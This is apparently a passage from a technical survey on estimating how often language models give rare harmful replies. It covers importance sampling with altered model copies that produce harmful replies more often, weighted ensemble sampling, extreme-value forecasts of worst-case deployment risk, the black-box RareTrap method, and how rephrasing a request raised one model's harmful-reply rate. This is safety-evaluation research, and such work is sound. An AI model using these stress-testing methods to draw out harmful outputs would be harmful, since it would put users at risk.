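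When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, GA-AMLS outperformed all the older methods on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, QLD performed best because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS samples from a fitted distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails.

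Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its lower score. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of $2^{256}$ outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$. Finding an example is usually easier than estimating its probability, but in this case it is much harder.

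### Rare replies to a single prompt

A harmful reply is usually a whole passage, so a tester can't define it as a single token. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of such replies. Their proposal distribution is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

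The group also mixed the altered copy with the original at each token. A 10% share of the original then caps the weight at 10 per token, or $10^{100}$ for a reply of 100 tokens. In the earlier mixtures, the same share capped the weight at 10 for a whole run. Switching the proposal to the original model after the first few tokens is more useful here, because later tokens then don't affect the weight.

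*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, without an altered copy. The method starts many replies to one prompt, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies replies in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large groups that seem harmless, keeping each group's total weight the same. If 2 of 100 equally weighted replies seem likely to fail, the method can replace those 2 with a total of 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004 instead of 0.01.

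Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Poorly chosen groups only increase the variance. The tester can also reuse the same replies to get an unbiased estimate for a new definition of failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce the new failures.

Even an accurate rate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at getting a harmful reply. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst rephrasing. Drawing 10,000 ordinary samples could not have confirmed the first figure, because even if every reply were harmless, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.03%.

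### Extrapolating to a larger number of queries

A developer may have a thousand test queries and expect millions of similar ones after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of them will be. They use each query's *elicitation probability* $p_i$, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and proceed as follows:

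1. Estimate $p_i$ for every test query and convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
3. For a deployment with $n$ queries, find the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Suppose the elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ at the threshold for the top 1% of queries and $10^{-4}$ at the threshold for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

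Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

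They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

The probability of at least one bad output can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

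Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because the model can calculate that in a single run. In a smaller experiment, the group sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of 1.5.

The forecasts can also guide a search. The group used them to choose which of two models should generate test queries under a fixed budget. This method chose the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

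All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues studied the effect of more queries, but not of changes in what users ask. They also warn that optimising prompts directly can turn up behaviour too rare to occur in practice. Falsifiers have the same problem when they find failures that depend on extreme sensor errors.

### How far the estimates reach in 2026

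*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs in commercial models, without access to their internals. Its method, RareTrap, draws a few Gaussian random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a separate open model to turn them into a string of tokens. This gives every prompt a definite probability. The paper counts an extremely long or repetitive reply as a failure.

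RareTrap finds rare failures by repeatedly keeping the prompts with the most severe replies and varying them. If it keeps the worst tenth three times and 30% of the final set counts as failures, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models and, for overlong replies, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 replies per estimate. The estimates changed considerably depending on which open model supplied the vocabulary, so they are presented as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates in deployment.

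OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, as Eshra and colleagues describe it, estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs in conversations that resemble real ones, but its estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare. Testers can therefore measure fairly common failures on realistic prompts, but very rare ones only on artificial prompts. By the $3/N$ rule, testers would need 3 million independent conversations without a failure to show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would still allow about 2,500 failures daily.
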